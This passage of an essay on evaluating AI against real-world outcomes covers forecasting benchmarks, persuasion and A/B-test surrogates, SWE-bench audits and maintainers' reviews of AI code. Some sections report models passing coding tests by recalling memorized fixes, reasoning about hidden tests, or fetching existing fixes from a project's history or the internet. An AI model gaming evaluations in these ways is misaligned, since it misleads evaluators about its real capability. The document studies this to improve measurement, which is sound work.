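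Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that events also depend on one another. Suppose the answers to 100 questions all depend on an election that either party is equally likely to win. A forecaster who says 50% throughout scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who answers with 90% confidence, as if one party had already won, scores 0.01 if that party wins and 0.81 if it loses. The gambler's average of 0.41 is much worse, but the gambler still beats the honest forecaster half the time. If dozens of models compete, the leader will often be one that guessed the election correctly. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single event affects all the results.

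Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four leading models forecast all 104 matches before they were played. Each model searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, draw or loss, and placed a virtual $100 bet on each match. None had a better Brier score than the betting market. The models agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, yet their betting returns ranged from −18% to +10%. Only one model made a profit, which is weak evidence of skill because luck alone would typically move the return on 104 even-odds bets by about 10 percentage points.

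### Training on what happened

Developers can also use resolved events as rewards in training, one version of Silver and Sutton's proposal to learn from the environment. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B, a language model with downloadable weights, this way. An automated system wrote 5,120 yes-or-no questions from news articles. Qwen3-32B saw only articles dated before each forecast, and a different language model later looked up what had happened.

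The reward was the natural logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to the actual outcome. A forecast of 80% scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. A forecast of 99.9% scores almost 0 if the event happens and −6.9 if it doesn't, so near-certain forecasts receive a much larger penalty when they are wrong.

For each question, the model made four attempts, and training favored the ones that beat the group's average. Suppose the attempts are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. If the event happens, training reinforces the reasoning behind 80% and 90%, even if the right probability was 70%. If it doesn't, training reinforces the reasoning behind 60% and 70%. The reward for any one question therefore depends partly on luck, and the model learns sensible probabilities only over many questions.

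The researchers tested the result on 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and on 500 new questions from their own system. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between a model's probabilities and how often the events happen. To measure it, they sorted forecasts into ten groups by probability.

| | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, own questions | Calibration error, own questions |
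|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.22 | 0.243 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.10 | 0.198 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-235B, a much larger model | 0.211 | 0.19 | 0.226 | 0.17 |

On the Metaculus questions, training improved the Brier score by 27% and halved the calibration error. On the researchers' own questions, the Brier score improved by 19%. These are large gains, but the original model was hardly better than answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25.

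Much of the gain may also come from better calibration rather than new skill at judging events. The expected Brier score includes the squared gap between a forecast and the true frequency, so an average gap of 0.22 adds at least 0.22², or about 0.05, to the score. The total improvement on Metaculus was 0.07. A fixed rule that adjusted the original model's probabilities to match past frequencies might therefore have achieved much of that improvement. Turtel and colleagues compared their model with repeated forecasts and with a larger model, but not with such a rule.

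A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between them. Another gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five favorites wins, so outcomes given a 10% chance happened 20% of the time. This forecaster is therefore less well calibrated, but more informative, and gets a better Brier score (0.0085 versus 0.0099, where lower is better).

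In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained smaller Qwen3 models on questions with short written answers, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. They argue that yes-or-no questions give noisy rewards because bad reasoning still has about a 50% chance of reaching the right answer. They found that rewarding accuracy alone made calibration worse, while rewarding a version of the Brier score alone discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions. They combined the two rewards, and their 8-billion-parameter model became competitive with much larger commercial models at forecasting events from May to August 2025.

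### Leaked answers

To avoid waiting for events, researchers often use backtests, in which a model forecasts past events as if they were still in the future. A backtest works only if the model has no information about the outcomes, which can leak to it in several ways.

When researchers test a model on forecasting questions whose answers are already known, their choice of questions can reveal the answers. For example, someone in 2021 might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a researcher puts this question to a model in 2025 and already has the answer, it must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

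Search engines also leak answers, even when searches are filtered by date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 resolved questions each. Later information often got through and substantially inflated forecasting scores. Some pages kept their original date after an update, and others displayed links to newer stories. To guard against such leaks, the system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) filters searches by date, has a language model look for leaks in the results, limits its other tools to the same dates, and blocks the websites that announce the answers.

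Even a perfect filter can't remove what a model learned in training. Paleka and colleagues warn that the training cutoff dates developers publish are unreliable, and that only a model's release date is a strict limit on what it could have learned. Turtel and colleagues' test forecasts begin in February 2025, but according to Chandak and colleagues, the Qwen3 models came out in April 2025 and have no official cutoff date. Some of the test events may therefore have happened before the model's original training ended. Leaked answers would also have helped the original model, so they don't easily explain the improvement, but the further training could have taught the model to use them better.

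The usual check for memorized answers compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier ones, researchers suspect a leak. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) applied a similar comparison to five leading models, using only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five did significantly better on the older half of the questions, which would normally suggest a leak, even though they couldn't have memorized the answers. The gap arises because a model's training data becomes stale and is less useful for predicting events further past the cutoff.

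Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of data from an ordinary backtest can separate this effect from memorization. A researcher needs outside information, such as scores from a similar model that couldn't have seen the answers. If both models would otherwise get worse over time at the same rate, the difference between their changes estimates the leak. A researcher can also look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, since ordinary knowledge should fade gradually. With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the tested cutoffs in five models that would have looked suspicious under the usual check.

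Even a faint trace of an outcome in a model's training data is enough to distort its forecasting score. Suppose a model would give an event a 40% chance without that trace, and the event happens. Its Brier score is 0.36. If the trace moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0.

Leaks also damage training. Chandak and colleagues had a language model write questions from about 248,000 news articles. Over 40% of the questions that passed the first checks gave away the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. Training on questions with those hints left in made a model worse at forecasting, possibly because it learned to look for hints instead of weighing evidence.

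### Questions that resolve quickly

Forecasting tests cover only questions with a clear answer by a certain date, and mostly questions that somebody found interesting. About half of the 6,402 questions in the ForecastBench data that Paleka and colleagues examined came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates. Among prediction markets, Polymarket has many questions about sports and cryptocurrency prices, and Manifold users ask things like whether they will go to the gym. A high score on such questions doesn't establish that a model could tell a patient how a treatment is likely to go.

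When a test includes several kinds of question, the average score can be misleading. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions are coin tosses and half are rare events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin tosses, and averages 0.125, where lower is better. Another has no special insight into rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin tosses, and averages about 0.10. The second forecaster scores better, though a government worried about disasters would prefer the first.

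Delay further limits which forecasts can be tested. Turtel and colleagues used questions that resolved within days or weeks. A live test of ten-year forecasts would take ten years, and by then nobody would be using the models. Live tests also can't put a new model under the same conditions as an old one, because the world has changed.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, deal with the delay by replaying past events. A model sees only news up to a chosen date, makes a forecast, then moves to a later date and tries again. The test covers 230 events from Polymarket between March and May 2026. Access to dated news improved the Brier scores of all 12 models, but the best still trailed the market, at 0.546 to 0.498. (Most of these questions have several possible answers, so the scores aren't comparable with those for yes-or-no questions.)

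Replaying events is quick and repeatable, but brings back the risk of leaks. It also requires selecting events. Ye and colleagues kept only events that stayed open for more than a week, attracted steady trading and had enough news coverage. They removed events that the market had already predicted correctly with near certainty, which excludes some of the market's best forecasts. So the market's lead on the remaining events can't be taken as its lead on all questions.

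*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a projection, based on ForecastBench results, that models would match the best human forecasters on questions of this kind around late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The paper leaves open whether their accuracy would extend to vaguer questions about the distant future.

### Does a persuasive-sounding message persuade?

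Most AI outputs aren't forecasts. When a chatbot writes a health reminder or a headline, the evaluator wants to know how it affects readers. Health communication researchers had this problem long before language models. They often show draft advertisements to a small audience, ask how persuasive each one seems, and choose the highest-rated one.

In *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007) combined 40 results and, after correcting for imprecise measurement, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude to what it recommended. They concluded that the ratings are useful for developing campaigns.

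The objection to this conclusion is that the correlation compares people, while a campaign has to choose between messages. In an invented example, two anti-smoking advertisements each have an audience in which half the people already plan to quit.

| | Average rating out of 10 | Tried to quit |
|---|---|---|
| Ad X, smokers who planned to quit | 8 | 60% |
| Ad X, other smokers | 4 | 10% |
| Ad X, everyone | 6 | 35% |
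| Ad Y, smokers who planned to quit | 7 | 70% |
| Ad Y, other smokers | 3 | 20% |
| Ad Y, everyone | 5 | 45% |

Smokers who gave higher ratings were much more likely to try to quit, but advertisement Y works better even though X has higher ratings. Smokers who plan to quit may like any advertisement that encourages quitting, so the strong positive correlation across people could appear even if neither advertisement changed anyone's behavior.

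To find out whether ratings identify better messages, researchers have to measure the effects of many messages and compare them with the ratings or predictions. Joshua Kalla, a political scientist at Yale, and colleagues did this with 172 campaign messages on 21 political issues. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that people who work in politics predicted the messages' effects no better than members of the public. Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that neither group did much better than chance. This is fairly direct evidence against choosing political messages by how persuasive they seem, even to experienced judges.

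### Experts who agree with each other

Companies use A/B tests to compare two versions of a web page, showing each visitor one version at random and counting how many buy something or sign up. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026), 15 people with at least two years' experience of running such tests guessed the winners of 50 of them from screenshots.

The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

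κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two sets of answers would match if each kept its own share of A's and B's but the two were unrelated. Kappa is negative when the actual answers match less often than that.

An example from the same study shows why correcting for chance matters. In 33 tests, version B won 31 times. An AI judge wrongly picked A six times and missed both of A's wins, so it was right in 25 of 33 cases, or 76%. But its answers would have matched the results 78% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.758 − 0.780) / (1 − 0.780) = −0.10. A judge that always picked B would have been right 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.

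The experts agreed fairly well with one another (average kappa 0.53) but not with the real results (kappa −0.03). They were right 48.5% of the time on tests that A and B had won equally often, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests. Because the experts tended to make the same mistakes, Dooskin estimates that the 15 of them supplied about as much information as 1.8 independent judges.

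This part of the study was small, and Dooskin labels it exploratory. With 50 tests, the experts' true kappa could plausibly lie between −0.24 and 0.17, so they may have had a little skill. They also saw only screenshots, while a company's own staff would know its customers and prices. An unnamed agency supplied the tests from its own library. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells AI predictions of A/B tests and could benefit from a finding that human experts do badly, a conflict of interest he acknowledges in the paper. The agreement between experts is the more secure result, and it is enough to show that experts can agree without being accurate.

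The AI judges had the same weakness. Two Google models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74 but with the real results at only about 0.2. The main judge did better when it was allowed to abstain on tests where its repeated votes were split. Its kappa was 0.31 on the half of the tests where those votes mostly agreed, counting only tests with statistically significant winners. A stricter version of this rule failed on the 33 new tests in the example above, although these were too few to be conclusive.

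Outcome labels from A/B tests can be poor too. The agency's library lists a winner for 336 tests, but in 148 of them the difference was not statistically significant, so the recorded winner might have been due to luck. These labels may partly reflect what the agency expected to win, which would make them look more predictable to experts with the same expectations.

### Clicks and votes as outcomes

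A well-run A/B test can show that a headline caused more clicks, but not that the clicks benefited readers. Suppose a health site finds that 4% of visitors click on a headline promising that a vegetable cures diabetes, and 2% click on an accurate one. The experiment correctly shows that the false headline attracts twice as many people, but a model trained on the result will learn to write similar headlines. Random assignment establishes cause and effect, but someone still has to choose which outcome to measure, as OpenAI found with its tests of GPT-4o.

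Engagement also differs from stated preference. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked each answer by votes against other answers to the same question, because all answers to a popular question tend to get more votes. They then prompted language models to write answers that would attract different levels of engagement.

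To attract more votes, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Real answers tended to get more votes if they had emotional appeal and memorable expression, and slightly fewer if they used explicit logic. Four language models also ranked real answers by likely engagement. The average correlation between their rankings and the votes ranged from −0.13 to 0.18.

When 100 annotators compared ordinary AI answers with matched real ones, they preferred the AI answer in 60% of 134 comparisons, even though they thought the real answer seemed more human in 93%. This suggests that the models don't simply misunderstand what people like. Choosing between two complete answers is a different task from scrolling past dozens and voting for one. The annotators' preference labels favor a different kind of writing from the votes, which record behavior.

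Votes don't show whether an emotional or a logical answer helped. An emotional answer may get votes because it comforts people or because it makes them angry, and a logical one may be correct or just neatly argued. Votes also depend on things other than the text, such as how early an answer was posted, since earlier answers have more time to collect them. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues stress that their results are associations.

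### Calibrating cheap judgments

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so companies would like to use a language model's predictions instead. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026), a paper from Spotify, works out when this is possible. It treats the model's prediction as a surrogate, a term from medicine for a quick measurement that stands in for a slower outcome.

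The method starts with past experiments that have both the model's predictions, Y*, and the human outcomes, Y. An analyst uses them to learn a calibration function, which gives the average human outcome for each prediction and each set of background facts, X:

μ(x, y*) = E[Y | X = x, Y* = y*]

For a new experiment, the analyst collects only the model's predictions, converts them with this function and compares the averages for the two versions. The model's raw predictions can be far too high or too low, because the function corrects them. But the method depends on two conditions:

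- Surrogacy: once the analyst knows the prediction and the background facts, knowing which version a person saw provides no further information about the outcome. The prediction has to capture everything about the version that affects people.
- Comparability: a given prediction corresponds to the same average outcome in the new experiment as in the old ones. The old data also have to include similar predictions and similar people.

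Persson and colleagues tried the method on headlines from Upworthy, a website that ran thousands of randomized headline tests between 2013 and 2015. They chose 417 pairs in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. The click rate was 0.116 percentage points lower for the questions. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, predicted the click rate for each headline ten times, and the researchers averaged its answers.

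| Method | Estimated effect of a question, in percentage points | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers | −0.116 | 100% |
| Raw model predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Calibrated with a straight line | −0.056 | 48% |
| Calibrated with boosted decision trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Calibrated with a random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The raw predictions got the direction of the effect right but recovered only 39% of its size. The paper reports that the two flexible methods at the bottom of the table closed the gap, meaning that the remaining difference could be due to chance. Their best estimates still fell about a third short, and 417 pairs are too few to tell whether that shortfall is real.

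Averaging the model's answers helps because random variation between them weakens the estimated effect. In a simple case, the method recovers a fraction of the true effect equal to

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

If the two variances are equal, one answer per headline recovers half of the effect. Averaging ten answers cuts the noise variance to a tenth, which raises the fraction to 1 / 1.1, or 91%.

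In a hypothetical example of calibration, a clinic texts patients to remind them to book a flu vaccination. A language model predicts that 50% of patients will respond to a plain reminder and 70% to a friendlier one. In past trials, messages with these predictions led 5% and 6% of patients to book. The raw predictions exaggerate the difference twentyfold, but the clinic can use the trial results to correct them. For another friendly reminder, the model predicts 60%. The calibrated estimate is 5.5%, and about that many patients book.

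The clinic then tries a message with a countdown clock and a link. The model predicts 70%, so the calibrated estimate is 6%. But many patients take the message for a scam, and only 2% book. Surrogacy fails here because the message puts people off in a way the prediction doesn't capture. Comparability could fail even if the messages stayed the same. If a real scam were in the news, patients might distrust all texts from the clinic, and a friendly reminder that once brought in 6% might bring in 3%.

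The old trials can't reveal either problem, because they contain no countdown clocks and no news about scams. Persson and colleagues propose a statistical test that can reject surrogacy on past data, but passing it doesn't guarantee that surrogacy will hold for new kinds of message. The method is therefore most limited for new kinds of message, where it would save the most work. The calibrated score is also risky as a training reward, because a system that writes to raise it will tend to move towards kinds of message that nobody has tested.

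Judging long-term effects requires a further assumption. If the clinic cares about illness rather than bookings, it has to assume that the model's prediction is a good proxy for bookings and that bookings are a good proxy for health, either of which may be false.

Persson and colleagues recommend a small trial on people before relying on the model for a new kind of message, with the trial's size depending on how serious a wrong decision would be. If the clinic first sent the countdown message to 600 patients, it would expect 36 bookings and get about 12.

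## Automated tests and maintainers' judgments of AI-written code

A programmer can run new code and often see within seconds whether it works. Programmers also read one another's code before adding it to a project. Researchers can therefore compare an outcome label with an expert's judgment of the same piece of AI-written code.

### How a past change becomes a task

On GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, people report faults in posts called issues. A developer with a fix submits it as a pull request, a proposed change to the code. The maintainers, who look after the project, merge the change into the code, ask for revisions or reject it.

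SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, turns these records into tasks for AI. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. Each task comes from an issue that a developer resolved in one of 12 projects written in the programming language Python. The AI receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own change. Software then runs two sets of tests that the AI hasn't seen:

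- Tests that fail on the old code and pass once the fault is gone.
- Tests that pass both before and after the human fix, which check that the AI hasn't broken anything else.

The AI solves the task only if its change passes every test in both sets.

The people who wrote these tests wanted to check one particular fix, so passing can depend on details specific to that fix. In one task, the AI has to make a diagram-drawing tool read the notes that programmers leave about types of data. The tests load a helper function that the original developer named get_annotation. The issue description doesn't include that name, so an AI can solve the problem and still fail the tests. In another task, the original change fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and the tests check all three, but the AI gets a description of only one.

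OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. For a second audit, published in February 2026, at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific details that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the task description, and another 5.1% had other flaws.

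The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that a model had trouble solving, and flawed tests are one reason a model might fail. The figure represents about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and the tasks OpenAI didn't audit may include more flawed ones. Three experts had already reviewed and approved all 82.

### What maintainers would merge

A SWE-bench Verified score of 60% does not necessarily mean that an AI can resolve 60% of the issues people report. In March 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a study comparing such scores with maintainers' judgments. The study used code changes written by four versions of Claude and by GPT-5, all released in 2024 and 2025. The changes were for 95 tasks from three projects: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest.

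Four active maintainers of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They decided whether to accept each one or request revisions, as they would in their normal work. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them where any change came from.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. METR took this as a measure of how much noise there is in such decisions, and divided the AI results by it:

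adjusted acceptance = raw acceptance / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because every human change passes the tests. The maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. These gaps imply an average test score of about 58%, and an average acceptance rate of about 23% before the adjustment and 33% after it.

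The adjustment treats every rejected human change as a mistake by the maintainer and assumes that maintainers never accept a change they should have rejected. If they accepted 68% of suitable changes and 10% of unsuitable ones, a raw score of 34% would mean that only 41% of the changes were suitable. The baseline is also uncertain. With 47 human changes, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. But even with a baseline of 55%, the average adjusted score would be about 41%, still well below 58%.

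Even when maintainers rejected a human change, they usually judged it close to mergeable. They rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to something they would merge. When METR counted AI changes as successes if they were more than 80% of the way there, the scores were still only about half the test scores. Strictness about finishing touches therefore doesn't explain the gap between maintainers' judgments and test results.

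The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes were poor in quality, for example because the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the project or didn't properly fix the issue. Tests are supposed to catch these last two faults, so part of the gap concerns whether the code works rather than how it is written.

The reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests but didn't do the job. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often, but many of the newly passing changes still had one serious problem, their quality, so its acceptance rate hardly rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Claude models.

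The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the Sphinx changes and only one the pytest changes, so it is unclear whether those gaps reflect the project's standards or the individual reviewer's.

Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually revises a change after a review. Better instructions might also fix many of the quality problems, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. It also doesn't claim that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. The maintainers reviewed changes for old issues without the projects' usual automatic checks, and may have recognized some of the human changes or guessed which ones an AI had written. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the AI. All five models are from 2025 or earlier, so the 24-point gap may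 not hold for later ones. METR found some sign that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the result depended on which models it included.

METR's estimate of a 24-point gap assumes that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests, which is in tension with OpenAI's audit. METR checked this assumption on 31 such changes for 27 issues and found a valid change for only one issue, but the sample is small enough that the true rate could be as high as 19%. If the tests failed many changes that maintainers would have accepted, the real gap is smaller than METR's estimate.

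### A newer benchmark with the same faults

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks take longer and are meant to be more realistic. On the 731 public tasks, the best models' success rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each one by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five experienced engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, which identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

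Some flaws lower scores and others raise them. Some tests enforce details that the description leaves out, and some descriptions point to the wrong behavior, so correct work fails. Other tests cover too little of what the description asks for, so incomplete work passes. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the review by agents and a researcher. Unlike a correct solution that fails, an incomplete solution that passes leaves no error message to investigate, which may explain the difference.

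The best score, 80.3%, is evidence that models were passing broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score 70%. To score 80.3%, a model would have to pass at least a third of the broken tasks, whether because the tests missed something or because the model guessed the unstated details or had seen the fix.

To find these flaws, somebody had to compare the tests with the request and decide whether they matched, because rerunning the tests would have given the same results. AI agents now do much of that work, but the engineers found more problems than the agents did, and a person made the final decision in both reviews. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so the true number of broken tasks could be higher.

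### Passing tests without solving the problem

A model can also pass the tests by remembering the answer. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects that also appear in models' training data. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new setting called edit_only, which the issue doesn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included statements that this setting might have been added in about version 4.1 of the software and that hidden tests would check the new behavior.

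OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about the benchmark over 15 turns per task. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or task descriptions in detail. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given little more than the task's ID, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, though the questioning didn't establish how many points memory adds to a typical score.

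The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how an agent with unrestricted access to commands can search the project's history for the existing fix or download the corrected version from the internet, so it may not need to remember the fix. An evaluator can prevent this by removing the later history and blocking network access, but tests that check only the finished code don't show whether the agent wrote it or copied it.

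Maintainers wouldn't notice that a fix was copied either, because it is good code and they would have every reason to merge it. They are better at catching a change that the model wrote itself and that satisfies the tests without fixing the fault. But they can still miss errors, as the students did when they judged programs from a model that had learned to pass two easy tests.

### Writing down what maintainers want

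METR's method requires a maintainer to read every change, which is too slow for testing each new model. In *Introducing FrontierCode* (June 2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues proposed asking maintainers for their standards in advance. More than 20 developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task, and also wrote the grading criteria.

| Question | How FrontierCode checks it |
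|---|---|
| Does the change do what the task asks? | Tests, which a language model can adapt to the names used in the AI's code |
| Are the AI's own tests any good? | Software runs them on the old code, where they have to fail |
| Does the change stay within the task? | Limits on which files and how many lines it alters |
| Is the code readable and in keeping with the project? | A language model applies a criterion that the maintainer wrote |

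Adapting the tests deals with the get_annotation problem, because an AI no longer fails for choosing a different name. Each task's author also tried to pass with a lazy or wrong solution, then wrote a valid solution that differed from the standard one to check whether the criteria would unfairly reject it.

Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed them. A change that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the weighted percentage of all the criteria it meets. A change that meets 75% of the criteria by weight, including every blocker, therefore scores higher than one that meets 95% but fails a blocker.

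One task is to add a function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, so the change would have passed a test of the program's current output. But if a developer later changes the function, for instance to write warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the change scores 0.

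Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, keeps this method but uses harder tasks, which come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if an issue describes a fault in one part of the code and a similar part has the same fault, the AI should fix both. The table shows how far each model's score fell between the two versions. Cognition supplied all the scores except the one for Claude Fable 5.2, which comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

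| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

An average score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of the changes pass every blocker, because a change that fails one scores 0 and no change can score above 100. If the passing changes average 80, about 61% of the changes pass. The score is therefore not an estimate of the share of changes that maintainers would merge.

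The models' scores are also much further apart on the new version. Kimi K3 was about 10 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the old version and is nearly 28 points behind on the new one. Both the tasks and the criteria changed, so the scores can't show which change widened the gap.

Although FrontierCode measures whether a maintainer would merge a change, no maintainer reads the models' changes when they are graded. Software and a language model apply the maintainers' written criteria, so the score is a prediction of a human judgment. Lu and colleagues describe many checks on the criteria, but not the most direct one, in which maintainers who don't know the scores decide whether to merge a sample of the changes. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin, and keeps the tasks private so that models can't learn them. Privacy protects the benchmark from the memory problem, but makes it hard for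 outsiders to audit as OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the previous version "Not enough info". (The same research group labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".)

The work on the benchmark also turned up faults in human code that maintainers had merged. A merge is evidence that a maintainer was satisfied with the code, but maintainers can be wrong. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the standard solution differs from the change that the project merged. For one task, an AI agent checking the materials found a security hole in the merged code, and Cognition reported it to the project.

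### After the merge

If maintainers approve faulty code, other people may later have to undo or repair it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) looked for such reversals and repairs at a software company whose technology chief had told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

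Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI with that of colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. From this comparison, they attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to AI use. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and the data can't show how much of it came from AI.

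The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a company that rewards pull requests may get smaller ones. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier changes fell slightly. On these figures, the company got twice the output with no loss of quality.

Developers revert a faulty change only if someone notices the fault, so the revert rate can stay the same while faults become more common. Suppose 4% of merged changes are faulty and developers notice half of those faults, so they revert 2% of changes. If the faulty share rises to 6% and developers notice only a third, they still revert 2%. The clinic that isn't told about patients who fall ill at home makes the same measurement error.

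People at this company were probably noticing less. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Each reviewer had twice as many pull requests to handle, and mostly coped by approving more of them without comment. Bug fixes per developer rose to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers were repairing old faults or new ones made by AI, and they conclude only that quality didn't suddenly collapse.

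These changes also affect what a merge means. In METR's study, paid maintainers knew they could earn a bonus for careful reviews. At the company, a merge in 2026 was more likely to mean that a busy colleague had approved the code without careful review, or that no person had looked at it at all. An evaluator who used merges to compare AI-written code from 2025 and 2026 would be using a standard that had changed between the two years. METR expects that standards in open-source projects could also change as AI writes and reviews more of the code.

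### From code to software that people use

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the effects of AI into later stages of software development. Using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, they compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers at the same time the previous year. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work on their own. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged, numbered version of the software.

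| Measure | Activity after adoption, as a multiple of activity without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

An evaluator could report that AI increased developers' output by 1,630% or by 30%, depending on the row. Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by human work that AI hasn't sped up, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage, A, with human effort, H. If the two matter equally, and both start at 1, the output with their estimate of how poorly one replaces the other is

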